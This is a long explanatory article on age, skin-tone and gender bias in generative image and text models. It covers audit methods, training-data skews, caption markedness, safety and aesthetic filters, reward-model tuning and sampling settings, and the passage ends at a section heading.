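# Age, Skin-Tone and Appearance Bias in Generative AI, and Whether a More Diverse Workforce Reduces It

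## How generators depict people, and what counts as bias

A generator is a computer model that produces pictures or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Prompts that mention a person often leave out most details about that person, so the generator has to supply them. The prompt "a person, photorealistic" doesn't specify age, sex or skin tone, but a photorealistic picture has to show all three. A story about saving money needs a character, who will have a name, usually a job, and some sign of age, even if the user didn't ask for those details. In research on this subject, bias means a consistent skew in how generators supply missing details, or in how they depict people of a certain age or complexion when the prompt does specify that trait.

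When a prompt doesn't specify what a person is like, generators tend to fill in the same details each time. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, produced 3,200 pictures with the late January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four phrasings that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the people as white and put their mean age at 26.5 years in Google's pictures and 31.7 in OpenAI's. Google's model produced 94% women and OpenAI's 71% men, although changing "a person" to "someone" gave OpenAI's model a female majority. Protagonists in generated stories tend to be young too. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 stories on 22 everyday subjects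 from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. In the 198 stories whose prompts gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and only 15 protagonists were 60 or older.

A neutral prompt names a person or a role but states no age, sex, race or appearance. A generator's default is what it shows when the prompt leaves a feature open. An audit runs many prompts through a generator and measures who appears and how. Following prompts more closely does not correct a skewed default, because a neutral prompt does not specify the feature in question. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test built on 1,831 prompts, scored four generators' responses to neutral wording on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures and had the highest stereotyping score of the four, 3.49.

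### How developers build a generator

*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes in detail how one image generator was built, and most others follow a similar sequence of steps. The models learn from pictures paired with text, many of them from the web. The Lens team combined public photographs, public synthetic images, private collections and images made to teach the model lettering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document that accompanies the product, lists public internet material, data from partners, and data from users and trainers. People who seldom appear in these sources will also be rare in the training data.

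Developers then discard most of this data. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the report on another image generator, describes a cut from roughly 10 billion image–text pairs to about 1.3 billion. The Lens team ran nine filters. Several deal with broken files, watermarks and near-duplicates, but one removes images that are too dark or too bright, and another removes images that a separate "aesthetic predictor" scores below 3. These rules don't mention age or skin, but they can still remove some people's pictures more often than others'. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which scoring models of this type rated images of some demographic groups as higher in quality than images of others. Some developers also add material back. Mage-Flow's developers made extra data for rare concepts, which meant someone had to decide which concepts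 counted as rare, and they changed the weight of different images as training went on.

Captions from the web are often short or wrong, so the Lens team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a new description, averaging 109 words, for each of about 800 million images. Captions can introduce a skew through what they omit. If the captioning model writes "an elderly man" for an old man but only "a man" for a thirty-year-old, the image generator will come to associate "man" with youngish men. Balestrio cites a similar finding by Wolfe and Caliskan that CLIP, a model that matches images to words, was more likely to label white and male faces simply "person" and to specify race or sex for others.

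Each training step mixes pictures with random noise, supplies their captions, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at recovering the pictures. Lens went through 800,000 steps, each on a large batch of images. When captions don't specify age, the model learns the mix of ages that appeared with similar captions.

The resulting model follows prompts, but its pictures can look rough, so developers usually add preference tuning, which trains it further towards outputs that score highly with human raters or a model imitating them. For Lens, GPT-4.1 wrote 8,406 prompts and up to ten marking criteria for each, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every picture 1 or 0 on each criterion. The raters' taste or the prompts can introduce a skew. The instructions for writing the Lens prompts include five examples of style, and the only one with a person in it is a close-up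 of "a young woman with clear skin".

Many developers also train a faster copy of the finished model, which can change what it draws when a prompt leaves details unspecified. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they were meant to replace. When the prompt named no colour, the fast models gave objects different colours than the slower ones did, and the size of the change varied about sixfold across pairs. The study covered only objects, but the same mechanism could also affect how models depict people.

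Two more stages occur when somebody uses the product. One is prompt rewriting, which alters the request before the generator receives it. In Lens, a language model expands short requests by following instructions that contain worked examples. One example changes "A woman standing on a street" to "A young woman standing alone on a quiet city street" and gives her long dark hair and a trench coat. The same instructions require the rewriter to preserve the user's scene faithfully. A separate set, which the team wrote for a benchmark, does tell the rewriter not to "beautify, age-shift, sexualize, stereotype". Commercial systems do something similar out of the user's sight. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that turns "a basic prompt" into a "thought-through final image".

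In the last stage, sampling, the generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step; Lens does this in twenty steps. The noise is new each time, so the same prompt gives different pictures. Settings that make the picture follow the prompt more closely can also increase a skew. Some systems then block certain requests or results, which also changes who gets seen. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* test, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession.

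Language models go through much the same process as image generators, but with text alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model that took most of its training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Rules about features such as length and repetition removed 76% of the pool, and an English-only filter removed a further 2.5%. Training teaches the model to predict the next fragment of text, tuning pushes it towards answers that raters prefer, and sampling draws each fragment according to its probability. If "Sarah, 28" is a somewhat likelier opening than "Sarah, 61", more stories will begin with it.

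### Four different faults

Complaints about biased generators combine several issues that need different tests. One is who appears by default, which neutral prompts reveal. For age, an example is the median protagonist age of 30. For skin tone, only about one in 400 of the GPT Image 1.5 pictures in Balestrio's audit fell in the darker half of the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, one of several scales researchers use.

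Bias can also appear in how a generator portrays a group that the prompt names, and much of the research on ageism studies this. Ageism is stereotyping, prejudice or discrimination based on age. Hostile ageism casts older people as a burden, or as holding on to jobs and money that should pass to the young. Benevolent ageism is warm towards older people but assumes that they are less capable and need help. When Sojib and colleagues asked for stories about an older adult, a younger character helped the protagonist in about 55% of them, and in one story a refrigerator locked a drawer of food for the owner's "protection". On skin tone, Alvero and colleagues gave 27 image generators the same requests with different racial and national labels. The top-scoring label differed among three automated measures of attractiveness, but the Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces scored lowest on all three.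 This pattern is relevant to colorism, which is unequal treatment by skin tone, both within and between racial groups.

Generators can also show a group often and flatteringly but render it badly, with blurring, wrong colours or the same face repeated. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike the faces in a set were, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. In Google's Imagen 4 Fast, the darkest-skinned faces scored 0.405 and those in the next darkest band scored 0.183. The model had produced only 40 faces in the darkest band, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For age, the nearest equivalent is a lack of variety in text. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

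The remaining fault can arise when a model is used to judge people rather than depict them, taking a description or a photograph and returning an opinion or a score. Sojib and colleagues report that Chen and others found language models expressed less hostile ageism than humans did, and about as much benevolent ageism. For skin tone, Alvero and colleagues used three attractiveness measures that are themselves models. On photographs of real people, two of them scored white faces above Black ones, by 0.23 and 0.38 standardized units, while the third showed almost no difference. Those gaps might partly reflect which photographs were in the collections.

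Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a generator will pass the others. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues audited, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones but also the most uniform faces.

### Reference populations and repeated sampling

A skew is always a skew from something. The group with which an audit compares a generator's output is the reference population, and it may be real, like the census figures for an occupation, or an ideal. Mucher and colleagues, who remark that "there is no standard benchmark for reality", used the US census. They took 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname, made 100 pictures for each with every generator, and had another model label the apparent race of each face. They then computed the total variation distance between the generator's shares P and the census shares Q:

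TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the racial categories. To take a simpler example, if a generator draws 90 men and 10 women for a job that is 60% male, the two gaps are 0.3 each and the distance is 0.3, meaning that 30 of the 100 pictures would have to change to match. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast both had a distance of about 0.31 on race, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had 0.45. But Stable Diffusion's distance came partly from its many Asian faces, and Mucher and colleagues note that its output looks more like the world's population. A model's ranking may therefore depend on the reference population.

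The reference also has to cover the full distribution, not just the average. The mean age in GPT Image 1.5's pictures is 31.7, close to the world's median age of about 31, but children and old people are nearly absent from the pictures. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares its generated pictures with 8,000 results from Google's image search. That can reveal amplification, a larger skew in the output than in the material it is compared with, but search results don't measure the makeup of the population. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) checks the output against a target distribution that someone declares in advance.

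A single picture cannot show any of this because, as Yin and colleagues observe, each image may be plausible and the difference lies in the distribution across repeated samples. If a generator shows an older person in one picture out of ten, a set of four pictures will contain no older person about two times in three, so a user who sees only young people in four pictures has learned very little. With 100 pictures the observed share will usually be between 4% and 16%, and with 400 between 7% and 13%. Comparing two generators is harder still, because chance alone makes them look different. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, 64 samples from each of two identical sources still showed an average distance of about 0.2 before correction. This is why Balestrio made 400 pictures per prompt and model, and why *GLEaN* (2026), a method for explaining bias to the public, blends more than 1,000 pictures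 into each composite portrait. Larger samples do not reduce labelling error, however, because every share depends on software or a human rater guessing the age or race of a person who does not exist.

### What is in dispute

Researchers and critics disagree about why generators have the defaults they do. Some mainly blame training data, because young and light-skinned people appear more often on the web and models reproduce or amplify that imbalance. Others point to developers' later choices about tuning, rewriting and what to measure. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, for example, reports how often sexual or violent pictures slip through but gives no figures on who appears by default. Still others trace both problems to an AI workforce they consider too uniform to notice what is missing. These explanations can all be partly true, and outside audits seldom separate them. Alvero and colleagues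 saw scores change between releases of the same generator but could not tell whether data, filtering, tuning or design was responsible, since all may change at once. Better evidence would come from comparing a model's output with its own training data, changing one stage while holding the rest fixed, or comparing the work of more and less diverse teams and raters. There is a separate disagreement about what a fair default would be. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or present a more equal future. Measurement can show how far a generator is from either goal and what trade-offs moving it would involve, but the choice also depends on what people want such pictures to do.

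## The view that training data is the cause

The simplest explanation for a skewed default is that the generator learned it from its training data. This can happen even if no developer prefers young faces, because a model trained to match the web will also match its imbalances.

There is good evidence that the available images are skewed. Balestrio cites work by Gleason and colleagues on online image searches for general words for people. The results clustered in younger age groups, and the most common skin tone was step 2 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Guilbeault and colleagues, in a *Nature* study of 1.4 million online images, found that women appear younger than men. Datasets that researchers assemble also have gaps. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) cites a review of 92 face datasets used to train facial analysis systems, which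 found that fewer than half of the datasets had even one picture of a person over 65.

### How a model learns group shares

While a language model is learning to predict text, its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Suppose that when a story introduces a teacher and gives her age, the age is under 40 in 70% of the training texts and 40 or over in the rest. If the model gives probability q to the younger ages, its average penalty is

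−[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. An even-handed guess of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an exaggerated guess of 0.9 gives 0.76. So training pushes the model towards the shares in its data and penalises both fairer and more stereotyped guesses.

Image generators are trained differently, by learning to remove noise from pictures, but a model that did this perfectly would also reproduce the mix of pictures that went with each caption. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, using a toy problem with a known answer. Handwritten digits stood for occupations and the colours red and green stood for gender, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the digits. When they sampled from the trained model without any extra settings, the share of red was about 2 percentage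 points away from the share in the training data. Coloured digits are much simpler than faces, and large generators may learn rare combinations less accurately.

### What captions leave out

An image generator's output for the prompt "a person" depends less on all the people in its training images than on those whose captions resemble the prompt. These groups can be very different, because caption writers tend to mention what they find unusual. Linguists call a word "marked" when it has something added to signal the less expected case, as "lioness" adds "-ess" to "lion".

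Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show someone over 60, and the captions mention age for 15 of those 20 people but for only 8 of the 80 younger ones. Of the 77 captions that don't mention age, only 5 describe older people. A model that matched this data perfectly would draw an older person about 6% of the time when the prompt didn't mention age, even though older people make up 20% of the photographs.

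Something like this does happen with gender. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined the captions used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Captions stated the mechanic's gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those in the other pictures. The study didn't count mentions of age or skin tone. The evidence for those traits is less direct and comes mostly from CLIP, the model that matches images to words.

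### How CLIP uses the word "person"

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and captions from the English-language web. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and training brings the numbers for a picture close to those for its caption. Researchers can therefore test which of several captions CLIP rates closest to a given face. These ratings matter for image generation because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP model to interpret prompts, and the builders of its training set used CLIP to decide which pictures and captions to keep.

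Wolfe and Caliskan used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with labels for apparent race, gender and age. For each face, they compared the caption "a photo of a person" with captions that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". The caption that didn't name a race ranked first for 47.9% of White faces, but for 5% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces.

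They did the same with nine age ranges. CLIP matched the plain caption to 48% of people in their twenties, about 58% of those in their thirties and 56% of those in their forties, but to only 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under 10. It also started attaching an age to women at a younger age than men. Among people in their fifties, it matched the plain caption to 47% of men but 25% of women. Awkward wording may partly explain why the plain caption did well, since hardly anyone writes "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old". But it can't fully explain the results, because CLIP matched nearly every child to an equally awkward caption.

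These results fit the near absence of children and old people from generated pictures, but they fit the youth of the adults less well. If "person" meant the ages that CLIP leaves unmarked, generators should draw plenty of people in their forties, yet the average age in Balestrio's Gemini pictures was 26.5. A surplus of young adults in the training photographs, or something later in development, might explain the difference.

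The finding on race has held up in a stricter test. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic faces made in White, Black and Asian versions, with pose, clothing and background kept as similar as possible. CLIP matched 51% of the White faces to the plain caption, compared with 1% of the Black faces and almost none of the Asian ones. In two sets of real photographs, the figures were 54% and 33% for White faces and about 3–4% for the other two groups. The gender result was much less consistent. Men matched the plain caption more often in one of the three sets, women did in another, and neither matched it in the third.

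A similar pattern appears in generated pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts and measured how alike the sets were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pictures of "a person" scored 0.71 against pictures of a person from Europe and 0.68 for North America, but only 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. The problem remained when the prompt named a place, as "a person from Oceania" scored 0.77 against Australia and 0.31 against Papua New Guinea. The similarity scores came from CLIP, which has its own skew, but Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pictures by eye and reached much the same judgments.

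### Tracing output back to the data

Wolfe and Caliskan could not look at the captions behind their results because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training set. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, can be checked more directly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find people throughout the collection and label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million of them. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half, it found no clear sign of race.

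Caption topics also differed by the race or ethnicity of the people pictured. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of Black people was 51% higher than in the collection as a whole, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high, and the share of White people was 22% lower. Everyday topics such as aging, pregnancy and flowers were most closely associated with White people, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that White people are the default in the collection.

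They then tested whether the share of women in the training data predicts the share in models' output. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They used two early versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on a larger successor to LAION-400M, to generate about 100 images of each category. A straight line fitted to the shares in the data and the generated images had an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other, meaning that the data accounted for a little under two-thirds of the variation between categories. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the test pictures. Curved fits added only one to three points.

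Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in the models. This is strong evidence, but the figure is an R², which measures how well the data predict which categories come out more female than others. If a generator drew 20 points fewer women than its data for every category, R² would not change, so another cause could still produce a large overall shift. It is also somewhat uncertain which data contributed to the bias, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned from OpenAI's separate, unpublished collection.

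The bigger gap is that the result covers only gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race but could not reach a conclusion, because too few captions paired the relevant words with pictures of non-white people. They had no labels for age or skin tone. The study therefore doesn't show that biases involving those traits pass from data to output in the same way, though it seems likely that they do.

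### How sampling can enlarge a skew

A generator that matched its training data would have the same skew as the data, but critics often say that generators amplify that skew. Amplification can happen even when a model has learned its data perfectly, because most systems don't sample directly from the distribution the model learned.

Language models usually have a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours whatever was already likely. If the model has learned a 70/30 split between a younger and an older character, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers:

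0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

If a low sampling temperature squares each probability before rescaling, a 70/30 split between younger and older characters becomes about 84/16, which cuts the older character's share almost in half. But the sampler chooses among fragments of words, not groups of people, so low temperature favours the most common single continuation, which may not belong to the most common group. Suppose the 70% is spread evenly over seven younger ages and the 30% falls on a single older one. Squaring gives each younger age 0.01 and the older age 0.09, so after rescaling the older character is chosen 56% of the time.

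Image generators have a comparable setting called guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In the ideal case, guidance of strength w makes a group's share proportional to

p(group) × [p(group | prompt) / p(group)]ʷ

where p(group) is the group's share when there is no prompt. Strength 1 leaves the learned shares alone. At strength 2, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 if the two groups are equally common overall, exactly as with temperature. If the larger group already makes up 70% of pictures in general, nothing changes. If it makes up 80%, its share for this prompt drops to about 58%. Guidance exaggerates whatever sets a prompt apart from the average picture, and this only sometimes favours the majority.

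Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real generators. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, stronger guidance tended to increase the share of men drawn for an occupation unless women made up more than about 60% of the people drawn for it at low guidance. They traced this to the images the models draw without a prompt, which lean female. In FLUX.2, guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96% of the cases where that majority was male and 40% of those where it was female. The results for race were less regular. In Stable Diffusion 3, the share of white people among singers fell as guidance increased, even though they were the majority.

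Real samplers only approximate the formula. The formula assumes that every picture within a group fits the prompt equally well, and it describes each noise level separately, but a sampler produces a picture through a chain of imperfect steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed these settings while leaving the trained models alone. Depending on the number of steps, 94.9% to 98.7% of the lawyers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew were men. They also trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The model's pictures followed this stereotype less closely than the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more closely when guidance was strong.

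Supporters of the data view can fairly point out that both shares in the guidance formula come from the training data, but someone still has to choose the guidance strength.

### The amplification paradox

Whether a generator amplifies its data also depends on which part of the data researchers compare it with. Roos and colleagues note that some well-known claims of amplification use real-world statistics as the baseline, and that comparison can't show whether a model has exaggerated its training data or just copied it. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with its training data. They had it draw 62 occupations, with 500 pictures for each of four short prompts, and measured how much further the gender split was from 50/50 than in the training pictures. At first the model seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57 percentage points on average, but most of that difference disappeared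 when they made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Basis of comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

Part of the reason is the unmarked captions described above. If "female mechanic" captions count towards women's share of the training images but the prompt says only "mechanic", the model will seem to have reduced that share, even though the prompt was never likely to produce the women in those images. A word can also have a different range of meanings in captions and prompts. Training captions with the word "president" covered heads of companies and clubs, while the short prompt mostly produced heads of state.

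The lowest figure in the table slightly understates amplification. About 60% of the captions stated a gender, and the model nearly always followed them, so its output was almost guaranteed to match the data in those cases. Among captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the skew changed direction between the data and the output. Some amplification is real, because in the coloured-digit experiment the shares moved away from the data as guidance increased, even though the labels used for training and sampling were identical. Long captions may hide this effect, since they leave less for guidance to exaggerate.

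On balance, the paradox supports the case for data as the cause, because a model that seemed to add a large skew of its own turns out to follow its training captions fairly closely. Users still get the larger skew, whatever its source, because they mostly type short prompts. Seshadri and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting the training captions to look more like the prompts people use.

### Generators with opposite defaults

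Nearly everyone in Balestrio's pictures was white, whichever company's model generated them, as would be expected if web training data were the whole explanation. But Google's model generated mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, a difference that shared training data can't easily explain.

Models can also differ in how they portray age. Porikli and Porikli found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a larger share of older people in low-income jobs (22%) than in high-income ones (16%). Flux-1 did the reverse, with 33% in low-income jobs and 52% in high-income ones. The study was small and people labelled the pictures by eye, so the exact figures may be imprecise, but the gap for Flux-1 is wide.

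Kim and colleagues found a similar puzzle. Researchers generally describe web collections as leaning male, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to lean male too when given no prompt, but Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 lean female. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models may have reweighted the data or changed the training objective, but they couldn't check because neither model's training data is public.

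A defender of the data view can reply that the training sets may differ a great deal, which is hard to rule out because companies keep them secret. But if the companies started from much the same web data, the differences would come largely from developers' decisions about what to license, filter out or give extra weight.

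## The view that tuning and evaluation choices are the cause

A developer who starts with a skewed set of pictures still decides what to remove from it, what kind of output to reward and which failures to count. Critics who blame these decisions argue that they sometimes add a skew the data didn't have, and that other skews survive because nobody measures them. Researchers can test this view fairly directly by changing one step at a time.

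### Safety and quality filters

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind on its own data. Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, the company built classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and removed the ones they flagged. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, engineers checked the effect by training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men.

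Captions showed the same pattern, with filtering cutting the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of the mentions after it. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of CEOs, so the filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women much more often than others. OpenAI didn't say how many pictures the CEO comparison used.

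The company suggested that web pictures might show women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. The cut-off also mattered, because engineers set it to catch nearly every bad picture and accepted many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

To repair the damage, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining picture the weight

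P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, so it counts four times in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But the weights only restored the skew of the unfiltered data, in which most CEOs were already men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later relaxed its broadest filters, partly because they had removed too many pictures of women.

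Filters meant to improve quality can have similar effects, and there is some evidence of this for age. A common method uses CLIP to score how well each web picture matches its caption, then discards the pairs with low scores. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. They then used face-analysis software on a sample that included about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The share of pictures kept differed by only 3.8 percentage points between men and women, but that gap has a large effect when the filter discards most pictures of both.

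Among children and teenagers, female faces passed the filter more often than male ones. Above the age of about 20, women's faces passed less often than those of men the same age. Faces that CLIP associated with Black people passed most often and those it associated with Asian people least often, so the results for race don't show a simple pattern of exclusion. Hong and colleagues caution that some websites have better captions than others, which could account for part of these gaps.

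### Aesthetic scores

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the best-known of the aesthetic predictors that developers use as filters, helped select the training pictures for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied about 1.2 billion pictures that it had scored. Among the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a popular cut-off for high quality, captions mentioning women appeared more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often.

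OpenAI's safety filters had the opposite effect, so the share of women in the final data depends on which filters a developer combines and how strict they are. Captions mentioning African or Asian people also passed more often than those mentioning Europeans or Caucasians. Taylor and colleagues note that this may be weak evidence about pictures of white people, because captions seldom mention that someone is white.

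Tests that alter the pictures suggest that at least one feared bias, a preference for lighter skin, is weaker than it looks. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated ones, made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, and ran every version through four scorers. On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Picking the best-scoring of four pictures would have shifted the average skin tone by about one step of the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. This shift did not appear with the real photographs. On average, the predictor scored the unaltered photograph highest. Making the skin lighter or darker lowered the score, and changing the lightness of the background lowered it about as much.

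Two of the other scorers did show a small directional effect on real faces, one towards lighter skin and one towards darker. But Xu's test covers only lightness, and race also involves features such as hair and face shape, so a scorer could pass the test and still favour white faces.

### Reward models

Preference tuning uses a reward model, which is trained to imitate human raters by learning from their choices between pictures. Developers use its scores to adjust a generator, choose among its pictures or compare it with other generators. Any irrelevant feature that sways the raters can therefore affect all three uses.

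Attractiveness appears to be such a feature. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs. Among the photographs, which should have been about equally realistic, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they considered more attractive. They did so even when asked about image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

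The researchers then used software to edit 40 facial features one at a time and measured how reward models' scores changed. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. For PickScore, one of the most widely used, youth had the second-strongest correlation, at 0.56. Edits like these can change more than the intended feature, but attractiveness also had a correlation of 0.35 with scores on unedited photographs for the one model trained partly on real pictures.

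Tuning produced the same pattern in new pictures. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further to raise its scores on a reward model called HPSv2.1, and did the same to a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both cases the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also tried leaving the generator unchanged and adjusting only the random noise from which a picture starts. Of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Most stayed in the same age group, but nearly all the others became younger, many moving into the 16–24 range. Even when the prompt asked for "an unattractive face", optimizing for the reward raised one generator's average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

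The same method can change apparent race. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not looked white at the start looked white by the end, and with ImageReward 76.1% did. People who had looked white at the start nearly always still did. When the researchers lowered the score instead, apparent race changed much less often.

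These figures rely on CLIP to classify race, which could inflate or reduce them, and the noise adjustment is more aggressive than choosing the best of a few pictures. But the prompts never mentioned race, so a neutral measure of quality should not have shifted the results so consistently in one direction. Raising PickScore scores increased the rate of sexual content by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

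Reward models do not all push the same way, as Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They started from one video generator and tuned separate copies with different reward models, using the same training method each time. The prompts described "a person" of a stated ethnicity doing one of 42 everyday things, such as baking or reading. The researchers reported the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, which converts to these shares:

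| Version of the video generator | Approximate share of men |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to favour men | 98% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to favour women | 65% |

This is the best evidence that tuning can set a default for gender. Two releases of the same reward model moved the share of men in opposite directions, leaving it 35 percentage points apart, although the generator had been trained on the same data beforehand. Cai and colleagues built the last two reward models themselves from 2.94 million pairs of pictures that differed only in gender, and reversed which picture in each pair counted as better between the two models. No comparable experiment has varied the preferred age or skin tone, but Mannering and colleagues' results suggest that one on age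 would find a large effect.

### Fine-tuning for style

Hobbyists and companies often train open image generators further to produce anime, comic-book art or some other style. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) compared 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024, including many of these altered versions. They had each generator make three pictures of each of 100 random objects, then used software to write captions listing what the pictures contained.

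They used three measures. Distribution bias looks at the things that appear without a request. The researchers count how often each one turns up, sort the counts from high to low, rescale them so that the most common is 1, and take the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that a few unrequested things dominate, so on this measure a low number indicates more bias. Hallucination measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt, X, and those in the picture, Y:

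H = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If the prompt is for an apple on a table and the picture shows an apple, a table and a bowl, two of the three objects match, so H is 0.33. The third measure, the miss rate, is the share of pictures in which a separate classifier doesn't detect the requested object. Vice and colleagues combine all three measures on a logarithmic scale, where a higher score means more bias.

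General-purpose generators, which the study calls foundation models, averaged −1.60 and photorealistic ones −1.59. Art models averaged −1.16 and animation models −1.15. The miss rate was 0.2% for foundation models and 8.3% for animation models, some of which drew particular characters regardless of the prompt. Over the 28 months, foundation models became somewhat less biased, while art and animation models became more so. The improvement was uneven. Stable Diffusion scored −1.64 in version 1.4, then −1.45 in the XL version and −1.77 in the later large version of 3.5.

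The study shows that fine-tuning can narrow what a generator draws, but its prompts were for objects, so it doesn't measure age, sex or skin tone. Style models are also often meant to have a strong skew. Someone who downloads an anime generator wants anime, though perhaps not the narrow range of ages and faces that may come with it.

### How averages hide failures

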